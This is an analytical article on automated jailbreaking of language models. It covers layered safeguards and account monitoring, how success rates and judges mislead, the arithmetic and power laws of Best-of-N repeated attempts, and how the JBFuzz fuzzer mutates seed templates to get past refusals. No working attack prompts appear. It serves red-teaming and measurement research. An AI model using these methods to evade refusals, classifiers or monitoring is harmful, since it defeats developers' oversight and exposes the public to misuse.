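# Automated jailbreaking by language models and fuzzers: whether attacks are becoming cheap, fast and continuous

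## What a jailbreak is and how attacks are measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Developers train chatbots and coding agents to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware or steps toward a dangerous pathogen. Users have looked for ways around those refusals for as long as chatbots have been public, at first by hand. Software now does much of the searching. Fuzzers send a system many varied inputs and use the results to choose the next ones. Attacker models are language models that write attacks, and they can send arguments to the model under attack (the target model) over many turns. Developers use the same tools on their own systems and also hire people to attack those systems. Both practices are called red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses.

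Claims that automation has made jailbreaks cheap, fast and continuous are usually based on a success rate. That rate means little unless we know which defenses the attack faced and what the researchers counted.

### How a deployed model is guarded

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further safeguards around the company's GPT-6 Astra model, including classifiers that run during the conversation and detection that runs afterward.

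A classifier safeguard is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes screening in stages. A fast classifier checks whether a message touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety policy, compares the exchange with a list of threats and blocks high-risk replies. The two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family also have a safeguard that monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests harmful text is coming, the system pauses the output until another check clears it. On a test set that OpenAI made deliberately hard, the combined system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

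Anthropic has a similar set of layers around its Claude Fable 5 model. Its classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, because a prompt that only just gets past the classifier is still one that could do little damage. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable Anthropic model, which may answer it.

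Account-level monitoring looks for attack patterns across many queries, users or accounts instead of judging each exchange alone. OpenAI can send an account that crosses a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then block more of the account's requests, withdraw some capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. This layer matters a good deal against automated attacks because a search program tends to leave a record of many failed attempts before it succeeds. OpenAI relies on this in its threat model for biology, where it is less concerned about one reply getting past one layer than about persistent probing, which it expects frequent refusals and bans to slow.

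The number of these layers an attack has to pass depends on the target. Someone attacking an open-weight model on their own computer faces refusal training and usually nothing else. On a hosted model, the two-stage monitor covers only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a harmful request in another field may not have to pass it. A request for exploit code has to get past the model's own refusal and the screens on input and output, and if the attack takes thousands of queries, it also has to avoid detection by the account reviewers.

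OpenAI's automated search found a jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, nearly the 83.6% it solves without a jailbreak. With the full set of safeguards on, the same jailbreak let it solve 10.0%, and after further fixes 0%. Many published jailbreak rates, including those in the robustness sections of OpenAI's system cards, are for a model without such safeguards.

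### Kinds of attack

A single jailbreak gets an answer to one request, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Each study sets its own threshold for "most". OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because serious misuse in cybersecurity takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model. If every turn needs its own jailbreak, the model's work gets worse and the attacker has to put in much more effort.

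Companies and their critics don't always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a hacker announced a jailbreak of it, and Anthropic said it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. In the same month, Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls. Anthropic then found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, and it classified the episode as a minor jailbreak. Anthropic was judging its own product, but a jailbreak that yields nothing new is clearly different from one that gets the model to help across a whole field.

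A static attack stays the same once written, while a dynamic attack changes in response to the target's replies. Static attacks are easy to rerun on new models, but they become outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of a fixed set of prompts on high-risk biology, while GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, refused 97.3%. The gap overstates the progress because attacker models wrote the prompts to beat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra had probably learned something more general than how to refuse known attacks. But none of the prompts were adapted to Astra, so OpenAI separately tests it against attackers that probe the model and adjust over several turns.

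Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A black-box attacker sees only what an ordinary user sees, while a white-box attacker can use the model's internals, such as its weights. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) add a gray-box category for partial knowledge and find that most published attacks on AI agents succeed with black-box access. Access also affects estimates of attack speed. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-5.6 could read the safety monitor's reasoning and watch the classifiers' labels in real time, which members of the public cannot do, so the hours the testers needed for a jailbreak don't show how long it would take someone without that access.

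### From hand-written prompts to automated search

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, users traded role-play prompts on forums, many of which asked the model to answer as a character without rules. Researchers had already begun to automate attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) had one language model write test questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies, finding tens of thousands. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) used the gradients of open models, which show how a small change in the input shifts the output, to automatically build strings of characters that made a refusal less likely when added to the end of a request. Some of those strings also worked on closed commercial models. Later in 2023, other researchers had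 an attacker model revise its prompt after each failure, without using gradients. By August 2026, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) had cataloged 116 distinct attacks.

### Attack success rate

Nearly all of this work reports an attack success rate, which is the share of either requests or attempts that the judge counts as jailbroken. Having two possible denominators causes a lot of trouble. Suppose a developer has told a cooking assistant never to give out dessert recipes, and two attackers each try to get ten of them. Attacker A makes three attempts at each recipe, and attacker B makes two.

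| Recipe | A, try 1 | A, try 2 | A, try 3 | B, try 1 | B, try 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brownies | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Cheesecake | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Tiramisu | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Baklava | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Trifle | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Pavlova | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Flan | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sorbet | – | – | – | – | – |
| Éclairs | – | – | – | – | – |
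| Macarons | – | – | – | – | – |

Ten of the 50 attempts succeed, so the rate per attempt is 20%. The rate per request counts a recipe as jailbroken if at least one of an attacker's tries succeeded, which gives 30% for attacker A and 40% for attacker B. If a recipe counts when any attacker succeeded, the rate is 60%. A study that stopped after A's first try at each recipe would have reported 10%.

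All of these figures are correct. The 20% is useful for budgeting queries, while the 60% is more relevant to a developer who has to defend against both attackers. The rate per attempt also doesn't show that brownies alone accounted for four of the ten successes.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found published studies that compare such figures directly. One much-cited comparison from 2023 reported a success rate of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one against the same version of Meta's Llama 2. The new method collected 392 replies to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while the older method collected only one. Both rates are percentages of requests, but they measure different things, so the gap does not show that the new method was better.

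Changing the number of tries can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, with 50 requests. An attack that keeps rewording the request scored 64%, and one that wraps it in layers of fiction scored 32%. They then allowed the fiction attack five replies per request instead of one and cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one. After these changes, the fiction attack scored 66% and the rewording attack 16%. The researchers changed both settings at once and did not repeat the runs, so the reversal is useful evidence, but the exact size of the swing means little.

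OpenAI uses both conventions, sometimes within one document. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, OpenAI averages over queries and reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. For jailbreaks over several turns, it sets a budget of *n* attempts and counts a success only if the model resists all of them. A model could score very well on the first measure and badly on the second.

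### Judges and their errors

Each of these rates depends on a judge, which is the person, model or classifier that decides whether a reply counts as a successful jailbreak. The crudest automated judge searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any reply without them as a success. More careful judges use a language model to score the reply against written criteria: whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

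Nguyen and colleagues ran keyword matching and a criteria-based judge over the same eight attacks on three small open models. The results differed most for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Keyword matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while the criteria-based judge counted four (2.7%). When the researchers read 50 final replies from Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. Keyword matching could make the same mistake on Fable 5, where a blocked request may come back with a polite answer from a weaker model.

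A lenient judge inflates success rates more when each request gets more attempts. Suppose the judge of the dessert test recognizes every real recipe but also passes one failed reply in ten. The 40 failures yield about four false successes, and the rate per attempt rises from 20% to 28%. The rate for "any attacker succeeded" rises from 60% to about 76%, because the judge has five chances to pass a failed reply for each of the four recipes that no attacker obtained. Studies that keep the best of hundreds of replies give the judge far more chances to make this mistake.

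Judges can err in the other direction, too. A third judge in the same study, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave the fiction attack no successes at all where the criteria-based judge gave it 37.3%. Chouldechova and colleagues put both kinds of error into one formula. If *α* is the true success rate, *TPR* the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and *FPR* the share of failures that it wrongly passes, then on average

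measured rate = *TPR* × *α* + *FPR* × (1 − *α*).

In their example, attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80% of the replies from each correctly. Yet the measured success rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This can happen if the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. A judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a comparison is fair. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, recommended in February 2026 that evaluators check their judges separately for each family of attack, since an average can hide a family that the judge often misclassifies.

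Human labels are a better standard, but they are imperfect because raters sometimes disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares automated judges with human ratings. In one of its two datasets, the raters' agreement was 0.823, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of the automated judges' apparent mistakes are on replies that reasonable people label differently.

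### Price, speed and persistence

How cheap an attack is can be measured as money per success, which is everything the attacker spent, including on failures, divided by the number of requests jailbroken. The result again depends on the denominator. If each attempt on the cooking assistant costs one cent, the test costs 50 cents, which is 5 cents per successful reply but a little over 8 cents per recipe obtained. The lenient judge would lower the price per recipe to about 6.5 cents, even though the attacker obtained no more recipes. The total should also include the cost of running the attacker model and the judge, which can be more than the cost of running the target.

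"Fast" can refer to the time or the number of queries an attack needs per success, and either may be the constraint. A program that needs 10,000 queries can finish in an afternoon on the attacker's own hardware, but on a monitored service it can get its account banned within minutes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of success against budget instead of a single percentage, so that readers can see how often an attack succeeds within ten tries or a thousand.

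"Continuous" is the hardest of the three terms to define, and few experiments measure it directly. It means that attacks keep working and that software finds new ones without human effort. A jailbreak may work for months after its discovery, or the developer may block it within weeks, as Anthropic did with the technique in the Amazon report. After a block, attacks remain continuous only if the software can find a replacement without a person supplying the next idea.

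## Theory: why repeated attempts succeed and what that does not show

Two theoretical arguments suggest that a patient attacker will always eventually succeed. One is a logical proof that no set of guardrails is complete, and the other is the arithmetic of repeated attempts. Estimating the cost of an attack from either argument requires measurements, and in practice success tends to come more slowly than the simplest arithmetic predicts.

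### Vassilev's proof

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that whatever guardrails a developer builds for an AI system, some prompt will get the system to disregard its rules. NIST senior scientist Apostol Vassilev gives the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026.

The argument builds on the first incompleteness theorem, in which Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any finite, consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million copies of "ab", but a long string with no pattern needs a program about as long as itself. Most long strings can be printed only by very long programs, but Chaitin showed that no fixed system of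 proof can certify this for any particular string.

Vassilev starts with a policy that marks some prompts as unacceptable. A "checker" stands for all the guardrails together. It receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. Prompts can have any length, so there are infinitely many unacceptable ones, because anyone can lengthen a bad prompt by adding harmless text. The proof then runs as follows:

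1. Choose a number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. Some unacceptable prompts must therefore need a program longer than *n* bits.
2. Suppose the checker could verify this for at least one such prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt that the checker certifies as needing more than *n* bits.
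3. This search program consists of a fixed part plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For large *n*, the whole program is much shorter than *n* bits.
4. A short program would then have printed a prompt that no short program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this last step is weak. The checker can't verify how long a program must be to print the prompt, but a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that. The proof also draws its prompts from the set that the policy already classifies as unacceptable and blocks. The argument would apply equally to a filter that refuses every message, which nobody could jailbreak. The conclusion may well be true of any useful chatbot, but this proof does not establish it.

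Critics seem to have published little about the proof by name, but some related results better address the case of a filter that refuses everything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that a guard can block all forbidden outputs and nothing else only if a program can always decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no program can, any guard that stops every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has a similar result for AI agents that run programs. Perfect security would thus make these systems less useful. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) found that theorems of this kind rule out 100% guarantees of security, though some rest on assumptions that limit where they apply.

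These theorems are about the worst case. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves such a theorem for a gatekeeper that reads AI-written programs before they run, and stresses that the theorem gives no probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle was rare and arose mainly with programs built to cause it. This rarity is limited comfort to defenders because attackers build their inputs deliberately, but it does show that the existence of a successful input does not mean an attacker will soon find one.

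Real models also limit prompt length. Vassilev extends the proof to this case, where a complete list of forbidden prompts could in principle settle whether any prompt is forbidden, but nobody could compile it. Similarly, in Pérez-Acle's time-limited version, everything can be checked, but for some programs the check takes nearly the whole time limit.

Even if we accept Vassilev's conclusion, it provides no method for finding the next jailbreak, as both Vassilev and NIST point out. It also gives no estimate of how long a search would take, and the theorem would hold whether that was a minute or a billion years. Vassilev hopes that constant testing and updating can make the search require more resources than attackers have.

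### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The length of a search depends on *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Suppose that *p* is the same for every attempt and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

*E* is the average number of attempts until one succeeds. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the attacker starts again. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

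If *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 1%, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average, 69 for an even chance of success and 299 for a 95% chance. The number needed varies widely, and 37% of such attackers would still not have succeeded after 100 attempts. For small *p*, an even chance takes about 0.69/*p* attempts and a 95% chance about 3/*p*. A developer who cuts *p* to a tenth therefore makes the search ten times as long, but the attacker still succeeds eventually unless *p* is zero.

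Vassilev's proof can't supply *p*. Even if a working prompt exists, *p* is zero for an attacker whose software never generates it.

By the same formula, an attacker with a *p* of 0.05% has about a 5% chance of failing 6,000 times in a row, so 6,000 failures are good evidence that the method used has a *p* no higher than that. A different method has its own *p*. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, discussed 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection and warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

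### Uneven requests and dependent attempts

Success rates for both one attempt and many are available for several models, so we can check the formula against them. The figures below are for prompt injection, but the arithmetic is the same. The Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from security expert Bruce Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, which were measured while the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards.

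| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the success rate in every case. For Opus 4.5, the overestimate grows from about 5 percentage points at ten attempts to 36 at a hundred. Success also depends on the setting. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed.

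The formula probably overshoots mainly because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose *p* is 2% for half of the requests and zero for the other half. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts 95% success after 299 attempts. In fact, nearly all of the easier requests succeed and none of the others do, so the success rate levels off at 50%. Whenever *p* varies between requests, putting the average into the formula overestimates the success rate.

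Attempts at the same request may also be copies of one another. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a hundred attempts in their own experiment were practically one, because they had sent identical prompts to a model with its randomness turned off. They turned the randomness on and reran everything. Even then, a separate classifier that stopped 95.6% of attempts failed on only 10 of 100 requests after 100 attempts at each, where the formula gives about 99. The classifier saw the same prompt each time and gave the same verdict. Another defense, in which the target model judged the request afresh as part of each answer, stopped 99.8% of attempts but still failed on 12 requests.

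Dependence between attempts can also favor the attacker. A dynamic attack uses earlier failures to choose the next prompt, so its fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than its first. A formula based on the first attempt's success rate would then underestimate the attacker's overall chance of success.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The best-known experiment on repetition alone is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024). The researchers took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and sent each in up to 10,000 versions with small random changes to the text. They used a language model to judge the replies, then read every reply it flagged. They counted a reply as a success even if it gave only part of the help requested.

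The attack eventually succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered attempt had succeeded on 0.6% with Sonnet and none with Gemini. Much of the improvement came from the random changes. After 500 attempts, altered requests had succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as unaltered ones on three leading models. But when the researchers re-sent a text prompt that had worked, it worked again only about 30% of the time, so the method was mostly finding prompts that succeeded by chance, few of which worked reliably.

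These models are now old, and the researchers had switched off Gemini's optional safety filter on the grounds that an attacker would do so. The result that lasted is the shape of the curve. If *N* is the number of attempts and ASR the share of requests jailbroken, the data roughly fit a power law:

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*).

The researchers fitted the constants *a* and *b* separately for each model. When ASR is close to 100%, the left side is nearly equal to the share of requests for which no attempt has yet succeeded. Sonnet's success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.28. At that value, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the left side roughly in half. This decline is far slower than under the simple formula. If all the requests had been equally hard, a success rate of 41% after 100 attempts would have meant more than 99% after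 1,000.

### Where the power law comes from

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the Best-of-N data one request at a time in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The simple formula worked well for each request, and the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially as attempts increased. The power law appeared only in the average over requests, because a few requests had an extremely small *p*.

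In a made-up set of requests, for example, half have a *p* of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on, with each group half as large as the one before and its *p* a tenth as high. After 100 attempts at each request, about 33% of the requests have still not succeeded. After 1,000 attempts the share is 16%, and after 10,000 it is 8%. Each tenfold increase in attempts gets through roughly one more group, which halves the share that remains. That share therefore follows a power law with a *b* of 0.30, close to Sonnet's, even though each request on its own follows the simple formula.

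The general result needs only the distribution of *p* near zero. If the density of requests there is *Cp*^(*b*−1), the share still standing after *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k*, which for small *p* is close to *e*^(−*kp*). Integrating gives

∫ *Cp*^(*b*−1) *e*^(−*kp*) d*p* ≈ *C*Γ(*b*) *k*^(−*b*),

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant for any given *b*. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average implies this kind of pile-up of very hard requests. The account explains an exception in the original data as well. Success against Llama 3 8B, a small open model, rose faster than a power law. Every request had fallen within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the curve.

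Requests that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each took, and the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means an identical order. A test set with a few more hard requests would give a noticeably flatter curve.

### Extending the curve

Testers would like to predict the success rate at ten thousand attempts from only a hundred. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted text success rates at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though they underestimated the rates for the models with the highest final success rates. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 attempts at each request to estimate how *p* varies across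 requests. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They warn that the estimates may change with a different set of requests.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In tests of small open models on 400 requests, the exponent *b* rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts was far off at 10,000. In Biroli's model, extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law implies, so assuming a fixed exponent overstates the target's safety against large numbers of attempts.

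Researchers also disagree about what shapes the curve after many attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, show that success follows a power law if the model is almost perfectly safe on some requests, and approaches 100% exponentially if an attack is strong enough to leave no such requests. Biroli replies that the test set alone can produce an exponential finish, because once only the hardest request is left, the curve follows that request. In both explanations, this part of the curve depends on a handful of requests, so it is a poor basis for predicting how attacks will do on other requests.

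The judge can distort these curves even more. Given the same replies, one of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% as harmful and another flagged 0.3%. In a human audit, only 14% of the replies flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the second. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating unaltered requests many times gave a success rate of 100% with keyword matching, 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal manual review. Repetition does seem to work, but some of its measured success is due to judge error.

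Extending a curve also assumes that the attacker can keep going and that the target stays the same. A monitored service breaks the first assumption because it can ban the attacker's account. Suppose *p* is 1% and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker with a single account has only about a 17% chance of succeeding before the ban. One who can keep opening new accounts still needs 100 attempts on average, but loses about five accounts along the way. Bans therefore increase the number of accounts needed per success without changing *p*, and they stop the attack only if new accounts are hard to get or the service can link them to the old ones.

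A patch changes *p*, and failed attempts from before the patch don't bring the attacker any closer to success. If *p* falls from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker who has already failed 500 times still needs another 1,000 attempts on average. Blocking individual prompts would do little against Best-of-N, which generates a new prompt for each attempt, so the developer has to make the model or its classifiers less sensitive to that whole kind of variation. If this works, *p* drops to nearly zero and the success curve flattens. The attacker can switch to another method, but the old method's curve gives no estimate of the new method's *p*.

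## Laboratory experiments with fuzzers

An attacker whose method stops working needs to find another, and fuzzers automate that search. They come from software testing. Researchers have used them on language models since 2023 and often report success on more than 90% of requests. A fuzzer will also do well if someone gives it good starting prompts, so those rates don't show that the search itself works. A fuzzer that depends on such prompts can't keep finding new attacks without human help.

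### Fuzzing ordinary software

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Fuzzer*, trace fuzzing back to work by Miller and colleagues in 1990. The simplest fuzzers send random input and wait for a crash. Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL also track coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests have run. They repeat four steps:

1. Choose a seed, which is a starting input such as a small image file.
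2. Mutate it, for example by flipping a few bits.
3. Run the program on the result and record which parts of the code run.
4. If the program crashes, save the input as evidence of a bug. If it runs code that no earlier input reached, add the input to the pool of seeds, even without a crash.

The last step can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a program crashes only when a file begins with the letters CAKE, and it checks the letters one at a time. Each letter is one byte, with 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that tries all four at random needs 256⁴ attempts on average, or about 4.3 billion. A coverage-guided fuzzer detects that new code runs when a file starting with C passes the first check. It keeps that file and works on the second letter. If each mutation changes one of the four bytes at random, each letter takes about 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts on average, and the whole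 word takes about 4,100.

Gohil (2025), in *JBFuzz*, cites Google's ClusterFuzz, which has found thousands of bugs in the Chrome browser and other software by fuzzing continuously.

Language models reveal little of this partial progress. A model does almost the same arithmetic on every prompt, only with different numbers, so one harmless question already runs nearly all of its code. A refusal also tends to look the same whether the prompt nearly worked or had no chance. A crash is unmistakable, but a person or a program has to judge whether a reply is harmful. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their fuzzer has neither code coverage nor crashes to guide it.

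### Substitutes for code coverage

Some researchers have tried to measure coverage inside the model. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons (the units that do its calculations) that a set of tests activates. A finer version divides each neuron's range of activity into bands and counts how many the tests reach. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that jailbreaks and ordinary queries differ significantly on such measures. A detector based on neuron activity told the two apart with 93.61% accuracy, and the study also used coverage to guide how new jailbreaks were generated.

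This approach needs access to the model's internals, so black-box attackers can't use it. More fundamentally, a strange poem might activate many unused neurons without bringing the model any closer to helping with a forbidden request, whereas each new piece of code in the CAKE example was a step toward the crash.

Research on the idea is still at an early stage. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) evaluated existing criteria using noise-like changes to the input and left deliberate attacks, such as prompt injection, to future work. According to the study, extending coverage testing to those attacks will probably require new threat models and new ways of mutating prompts, and the cost of running large models is another obstacle.

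*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses coverage in a looser sense. The tester draws up a grid of risk categories against attack styles, and the program mutates existing prompts and keeps the best one for each cell. This encourages the program to look for many kinds of attack, whereas most evolutionary searches refine a single solution. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming as the first method to search for attacks on language models in this way.

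One run can produce hundreds of prompts, but the tester fixes the categories in advance, so a full grid shows only that the attacks cover the tester's list. The method also takes a lot of computing power and is unlikely to produce a prompt for one specific request. It is therefore more useful to a developer looking for weak spots than to an attacker with a particular goal. *RainbowPlus* (2025) produces more prompts by storing several in each cell instead of one, but it still relies on predefined categories.

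### How JBFuzz works

Vasudev Gohil released the fuzzer JBFuzz in March 2025. Its only feedback is whether a classifier judged a reply harmful. It measures no coverage, although it is known as a coverage-guided fuzzer.

Before it starts, the fuzzer needs a pool of seeds and a fast judge. The seeds are templates, passages of text with a gap for the question, and Gohil had ChatGPT write new ones. To judge a reply, an embedding model turns it into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and a small classifier trained on labeled examples uses the list to predict whether the reply is harmful. Gohil reused 7,700 examples from the GPTFuzzer project, which four researchers had labeled by hand over about three days.

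Against the cooking assistant that must refuse dessert recipes, one round of JBFuzz would go like this:

1. The program picks a question at random from its list, say the one asking for a brownie recipe.
2. It picks a seed, favoring those that have worked before. Suppose it picks seed 4.
3. It goes through the seed and replaces some of the words with synonyms, so that "a quiet kitchen" might become "a silent kitchen". It leaves the gap as it is.
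4. It puts the brownie question in the gap and sends the whole text to the assistant.
5. The judge decides whether the reply contains a recipe. If it does, the program saves the prompt and makes seed 4 more likely to come up again. If not, nothing changes.

The next round might try tiramisu with a different seed. The published algorithm never adds successful variants to the pool. Each round starts from one of the original seeds, so the program learns which of them work best, but small improvements can't build on one another as they did in the CAKE example.

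Gohil designed JBFuzz for speed. Word substitution produces about 389 variants per second, compared with fewer than one when a language model does the rewriting. The judge is 16 times as fast as GPT-4o and was more accurate on the labeled test examples. However, the fuzzer spends about 94% of its time waiting for the target to reply, so these gains have a limited effect on the attack's total time. A round took roughly nine seconds on average, and rewriting by a language model would have added a little over one second. The target's provider therefore has a lot of control over the attack's pace. For example, Gemini 2.0 was slower per round than several other models because its free tier allowed only ten requests a minute.

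### Results and limits of the JBFuzz test

Gohil ran JBFuzz on nine models with 100 harmful questions. A run ended when the judge had rated at least one reply to every question as harmful, or after 1,000 rounds or three hours. The time limit for DeepSeek-R1 was 12 hours because its service was slow.

JBFuzz succeeded on all 100 questions with eight of the models and on 91 with Llama 2, for an average of 99% of questions. It needed about seven queries and 60 seconds per question. It used an average of about 3,100 tokens per question, which would cost around one cent at GPT-4o's prices. The success rate per attempt was lower, ranging from 34% with Llama 2 to 97% with Gemini 2.0.

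Llama 2, released in July 2023, was the oldest target and the most resistant. It was harder to jailbreak than a Llama 3 model of about the same size, so newer models are not necessarily more resistant. The newest target was DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Gohil did not test any of Anthropic's Claude models.

The study provides little evidence of how much the replies would have helped anyone. Gohil wanted to measure whether models could be jailbroken, not the quality of their answers, and capped each reply at 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 words. A reply of that length can show that a model has stopped refusing, but not that it would complete a long or difficult task. Gohil also acknowledges that the automated judge makes mistakes, and did not check the flagged replies by hand.

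The only added safeguard in the test was a perplexity filter, which blocks text with unusually improbable word sequences. All the successful prompts passed it, as expected, since they were fluent stories with a few synonyms swapped in. The test did not include a separate classifier or account-level monitoring, so the 99% figure is mainly evidence of how well the models' own training resisted the attacks.

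### Search or seeds

JBFuzz picks a question at random in every round, so many of its queries went to questions it had already succeeded on. An average of seven queries per question therefore doesn't mean that the fuzzer usually fails several times before it succeeds.

The waste is easy to calculate. Suppose every prompt worked the first time. When *k* of the 100 questions have not yet come up, the chance that the next pick is one of them is *k*/100, so the average wait is 100/*k* rounds. Adding up these waits gives

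100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519 rounds.

Even a perfect attack would therefore take about 5.2 queries per question. The run on GPT-3.5 was luckier and finished in 380 rounds, or the reported 3.8 queries per question. About 89% of those rounds succeeded, so the program might have needed little more than one query per question if it had dropped each question after its first success.

These attacks were even easier than the headline figure indicates. Most of the seeds were good enough from the start, so the fuzzer had little left to search for. When Gohil made JBFuzz choose seeds at random, it still succeeded on all 100 questions with GPT-3.5, and 67% of its rounds succeeded. Favoring seeds that had worked before raised that share to 84%. Another selection rule that also learned from earlier results did much worse than random choice, with only 32% of rounds successful and 12 questions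 unanswered after 1,000 rounds.

The share of successful rounds is a better measure here than the number of rounds, because random picking alone makes the total vary by about 126 rounds (one standard deviation), even for a perfect attack. The gap between random seed selection (624 rounds) and weighted selection (435 rounds) could easily be luck.

Changing more words didn't seem to help. The share of successful rounds was 89% when JBFuzz replaced about a quarter of the words, and between 73% and 84% when it replaced more. Gohil did not test JBFuzz without word substitution, so we can't tell whether the mutations contributed anything beyond variety.

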